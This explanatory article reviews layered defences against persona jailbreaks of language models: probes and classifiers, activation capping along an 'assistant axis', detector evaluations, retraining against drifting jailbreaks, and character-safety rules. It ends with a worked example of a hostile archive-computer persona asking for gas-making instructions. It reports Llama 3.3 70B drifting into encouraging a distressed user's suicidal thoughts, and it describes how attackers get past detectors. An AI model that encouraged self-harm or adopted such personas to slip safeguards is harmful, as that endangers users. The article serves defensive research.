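The probe monitors every exchange and escalates some to a larger classifier, about 5.5 per cent in a month-long trial on real traffic. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe's a weight of 55 per cent and the classifier's 45. The pair works well because the two make different mistakes, and their scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers.

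The researchers compared the systems by inviting people to try to make them answer eight forbidden questions. They counted a serious vulnerability when a single attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Computing cost, older pair = 100% | Serious vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair: prompt and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
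| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small and large classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and convincing. The evidence for fewer refusals is weaker than the paper's headline suggests. It compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with 0.38 per cent for the older pair, but the researchers' own version of that pair refused only 0.073 per cent, so most of the fall came before they added the exchange classifier or the probe.

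Such small counts also make it hard to rank the newer systems by security. At the rate found for the small and large classifier, 198,000 attempts would turn up between one and two vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is not much of an improvement. Ranking is also hard because the systems protected different Claude models and the researchers changed the questions and payments between rounds.

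Still, in an estimated 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the normal detail. Nobody in the paid programme had found one against the small and large classifier either. Experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The attack success rate with a probe alone was about 1.4 per cent on a set of about 7,000 recorded exchanges. The rate would probably be higher against live attackers, who can change their approach when the probe stops them.

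Probes of this kind look for dangerous content. Lu and colleagues instead measured how far a model had moved from its usual character. Much as in the work on persona vectors, they averaged the model's internal state in different conditions and subtracted:

Assistant Axis = average state as the ordinary assistant − average state across other roles

A model's position along this axis shows how closely its behavior matches the assistant's. In long simulated conversations, models stayed close to the assistant while helping with code or writing, but moved away during therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The researchers call this movement persona drift, and it happened without a jailbreak. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

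The axis would be a poor detector of hostile personas on its own, because a distressed user can move the model along it as a jailbreak does, and distance from the assistant does not distinguish a demon persona from an angel persona. The "toxic persona" feature is more specific, but pasted-in offensive passages can also activate it.

Lu and colleagues used the axis to correct the model instead of raising an alarm. Their method, activation capping, changes the internal state **h** as follows:

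**h** ← **h** − **v** × min(**h** · **v** − τ, 0)

The vector **v** is the axis, with length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the model's position is 2, the bracket gives −3 and the formula raises the position to 5. A position of 8 makes the bracket 0 and stays unchanged. The researchers set τ near the assistant's usual position and applied the cap at several neighbouring layers, which are successive stages of the model's processing.

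With the best settings, capping reduced harmful replies to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Without capping, 65 to 89 per cent of attempts succeeded, so roughly 26 to 35 per cent would still succeed with it. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall.

In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information. With the cap, Qwen still accepted the role but suggested legal alternatives or refused. None of the four ability tests measured acting, so the cap might also make the villains Qwen plays for a novelist noticeably tamer.

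A company can apply a probe or a cap only if it has access to the model's internals. Most businesses that rent a commercial model don't, and would have to rely on its developer to apply them. Lu and colleagues did not test the cap on any model in reasoning mode.

### CloneGuard's layers compared

CloneGuard publishes scores for its patterns, its classifier and both together. The scores come from tests on attacks against AI agents and don't measure performance on personas specifically. The two figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

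| Layer | Test texts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 regular-expression rules | Not stated | 91.3% | 23.3% | 37.1% |
| Classifier | 6,472 texts | 96.2% | 93.7% | 94.3% |
| Both together | 185 attacks and 234 harmless texts | about 74% | 80.5% | about 77% |

Recall is 93.7 per cent for the classifier alone and 80.5 per cent for the classifier combined with the patterns. The difference must come from different texts or settings, because adding a detector that can only raise extra alarms never lowers recall.

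The developers scored the classifier by fivefold cross-validation. They divided the 6,472 texts into five parts and tested the classifier on each part after training it on the other four. The test texts therefore came from the same collection as the training texts and may have included near-copies of them. For the combined score, they used a different set of attacks and the finished product's settings. The proportion of attacks to harmless texts, which affects precision, may also have differed. To learn what each layer adds, they would have to run all three versions on the same new texts with the same settings.

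The combination flagged 52 of the 234 harmless texts (22.2 per cent), blocking nine and only showing a warning for the other 43. On agents' tool results from an independent source, the classifier caught every attack but also flagged 43 per cent of the harmless samples. It seems to have learned what attacks look like better than the variety of harmless text.

CloneGuard's results by attack type give a better reason to keep both layers. The patterns caught 80 per cent of the truncated or fragmented attacks, while the classifier caught all of those that relied on rewording.

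How much a second layer helps depends on whether it catches attacks that the first one misses. If one layer misses 40 per cent of attacks and another misses 20 per cent, together they miss 8 per cent when their mistakes are unrelated. If the better layer misses only attacks that the other also misses, the combination still misses 20 per cent. False alarms add up when either layer can block alone. As Cunningham and colleagues note, attackers usually find ways around defences that once worked, and adaptive attackers still defeat many detectors.

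### Learning from new variants

Semantic detectors can also go out of date. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's prompts and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent.

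They then had the detector label each week's new prompts and retrained it on those labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, this reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4 to 0.3 per cent. The results were as good as when people labelled all the prompts, although people had labelled only the first month's.

The method works if jailbreaks change gradually enough for the detector to recognise most of each week's variants and learn from them. If a completely new kind appears, the detector may label it harmless and then train on that mistake.

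The test conditions also favored the detector somewhat. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates, which the researchers sampled by their popularity on a jailbreak website and combined with different harmful requests, so the detector could be given the same template many times. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers were not trying to evade it.

For unfamiliar jailbreaks, the team built a separate monitor that starts from the answer:

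1. If the model's reply contains harmful content, another language model separates the jailbreak from the request inside it.
2. The monitor combines that jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each concerning a different kind of harm.
3. If the new replies contain at least five different kinds of harm, the monitor classifies the text as a reusable jailbreak.

This approach should work well against hostile personas, because people typically share persona prompts that work with many requests. The monitor doesn't need to detect contempt, or even the presence of a persona.

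At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the monitor missed 4.1 per cent of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, while the retrained detector missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks overall. But the monitor found some unfamiliar attacks that the retrained detector missed. The monitor acts after the first harmful reply and needs several extra model calls, so it is more useful for alerting analysts than for blocking.

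Developers can generate new attacks themselves instead of waiting for them to appear, as Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026) do in *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*. Their personas are identities for the attacker, such as a doctor or a student, rather than characters for the target model to play. An attacking model writes requests from each persona's point of view and revises them until some succeed.

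The team collected 300 successful prompts and used them to train three small models to refuse and to name the forbidden goal and the tactic in each refusal. It tested the models on 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests. Recall rose from 0.26–0.36 to 0.96–1.00, and F1 from 0.41–0.53 to 0.96–0.98. The precision of 0.94–0.97 implies that the trained models rejected about 3 to 6 per cent of the harmless requests.

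When Morasso and colleagues attacked the trained models again, the results varied much more between models. In one test, the attack success rate against Granite 3.3 8B fell from 100 to 33.7 per cent, and the attacker needed about five times as many queries. Qwen 3.5 9B also improved greatly, but Llama 3.1 8B improved only slightly, although its F1 was as high as the others'. A high F1 on a fixed set of requests was evidently a poor guide to how well a model would resist a persistent attacker.

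The training examples were all harmful, which may have made the models refuse too often. Anyone using this method against hostile personas should include many legitimate uses of villain characters in the training data, or the model may learn to refuse those too.

### Keeping a character safe

A company that runs a role-playing service can't simply reject hostile characters. *The Rise of Darkness* (2025) describes the conflict between portraying a dark character in depth and keeping the output safe, using the Joker as its example. Dropping the character to stay safe fails the user, but giving a convincing answer that helps the user hurt somebody is worse.

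Liao, Wan and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both failures in *Stay in Character, Stay Safe*. They do not retrain the model. An attacking model writes requests that exploit a character's particular traits, and a judge scores each reply on safety, *S*, and faithfulness to the character, *C*. The aim is to maximise:

utility = *S* × *C*

Multiplying the safety and character scores penalises a reply that has a low score on either. A reply that scores 0.9 for safety and 0.1 for character gets only 0.09, while one that scores 0.7 on both gets 0.49.

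When a reply fails, a language model writes or revises a rule in plain English. Some rules apply to every character, and others describe how a particular character would refuse. The system also corrects failed replies and keeps the successful corrections as examples. When a user sends a request, the system adds the relevant rules and examples to the model's instructions. A human-hating character might then refuse with a sneer, which keeps the persona without assuming that a contemptuous character must be helpful.

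With these additions, Kimi K2 refused 95.75 per cent of attacks in cipher, up from 85.5, and 60.9 per cent of attacks hidden in computer code, up from 39.5. Its role-playing score rose from 24.6 to 35.4, perhaps partly because the stored examples show how a character should sound. The researchers also list AIM among their attacks, but their main results table has no column for it, so the table doesn't show whether the method stops persona jailbreaks.

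The method works through the prompt, so a company can use it with a rented model. It still depends on the model following the added rules when a user tries to make it ignore them.

Other researchers change the model itself. *Disentangling Intent from Role* (2026) trains a model against an evolving set of harmful personas to make the same safety decision whichever persona it has. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) trains a safe character into the model's parameters, because earlier work found that prompting for a positive character gave little protection.

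### One prompt through a layered system

Suppose a company runs an open model on its own computers and uses all of these defences. A user asks the model to play an archive computer that regards visitors as vermin and sees no reason to protect them, then asks for instructions for making a dangerous gas. The scores below are invented.

1. **Signatures.** The phrase "play the part of" matches the persona pattern. The contempt pattern looks for "hates" or "despises" and finds neither, and the prompt never mentions rules or limits. The full rule doesn't fire, but the software logs the persona marker.
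2. **Embedding check.** The prompt scores 0.74 against a threshold of 0.7. A novelist's request could easily score as much, so the company sends the prompt to a model judge instead of blocking it.
3. **Model judge.** The judge gives a score of 0.8 that the prompt is trying to bypass safety. The company blocks only at 0.95 because many of its users write fiction. It lets the prompt through but lowers the threshold for stopping the reply.
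4. **The model and its probe.** The model could refuse here, or the cap on its internal state could keep it closer to the assistant. In this case it starts with a few insults, and the probe's score stays low. When it begins to name chemicals, the score rises and the probe calls the output classifier.
5. **Output classifier.** The classifier reads the unfinished reply together with the prompt and stops it before the instructions are complete.

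If the user had asked the same character for the archive's opening hours, the first three steps would have gone much the same way, and he would then have received the reply, including its insults. The company can tolerate some doubtful alarms early on because the later layers can examine what the model does.

The signature rule seems to have contributed little so far. But the next day, an analyst reviews the exchange and finds an unusual sentence that the user appears to have copied from a forum. She writes a pattern for it, tests the pattern on a collection of robot stories, and deploys it that afternoon. She also adds the exchange to the classifier's training data, but the company won't retrain the classifier until the following week.

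When other users paste the same prompt, the new rule can block it before the model writes anything, so neither the judge nor the model has to run. The rule would save less time compared with a compact classifier, since CloneGuard's takes only about 16 milliseconds per text. But a classifier that has not yet been trained on the prompt may let it through, and until retraining, the new rule could be the only layer that blocks the prompt before the model responds.
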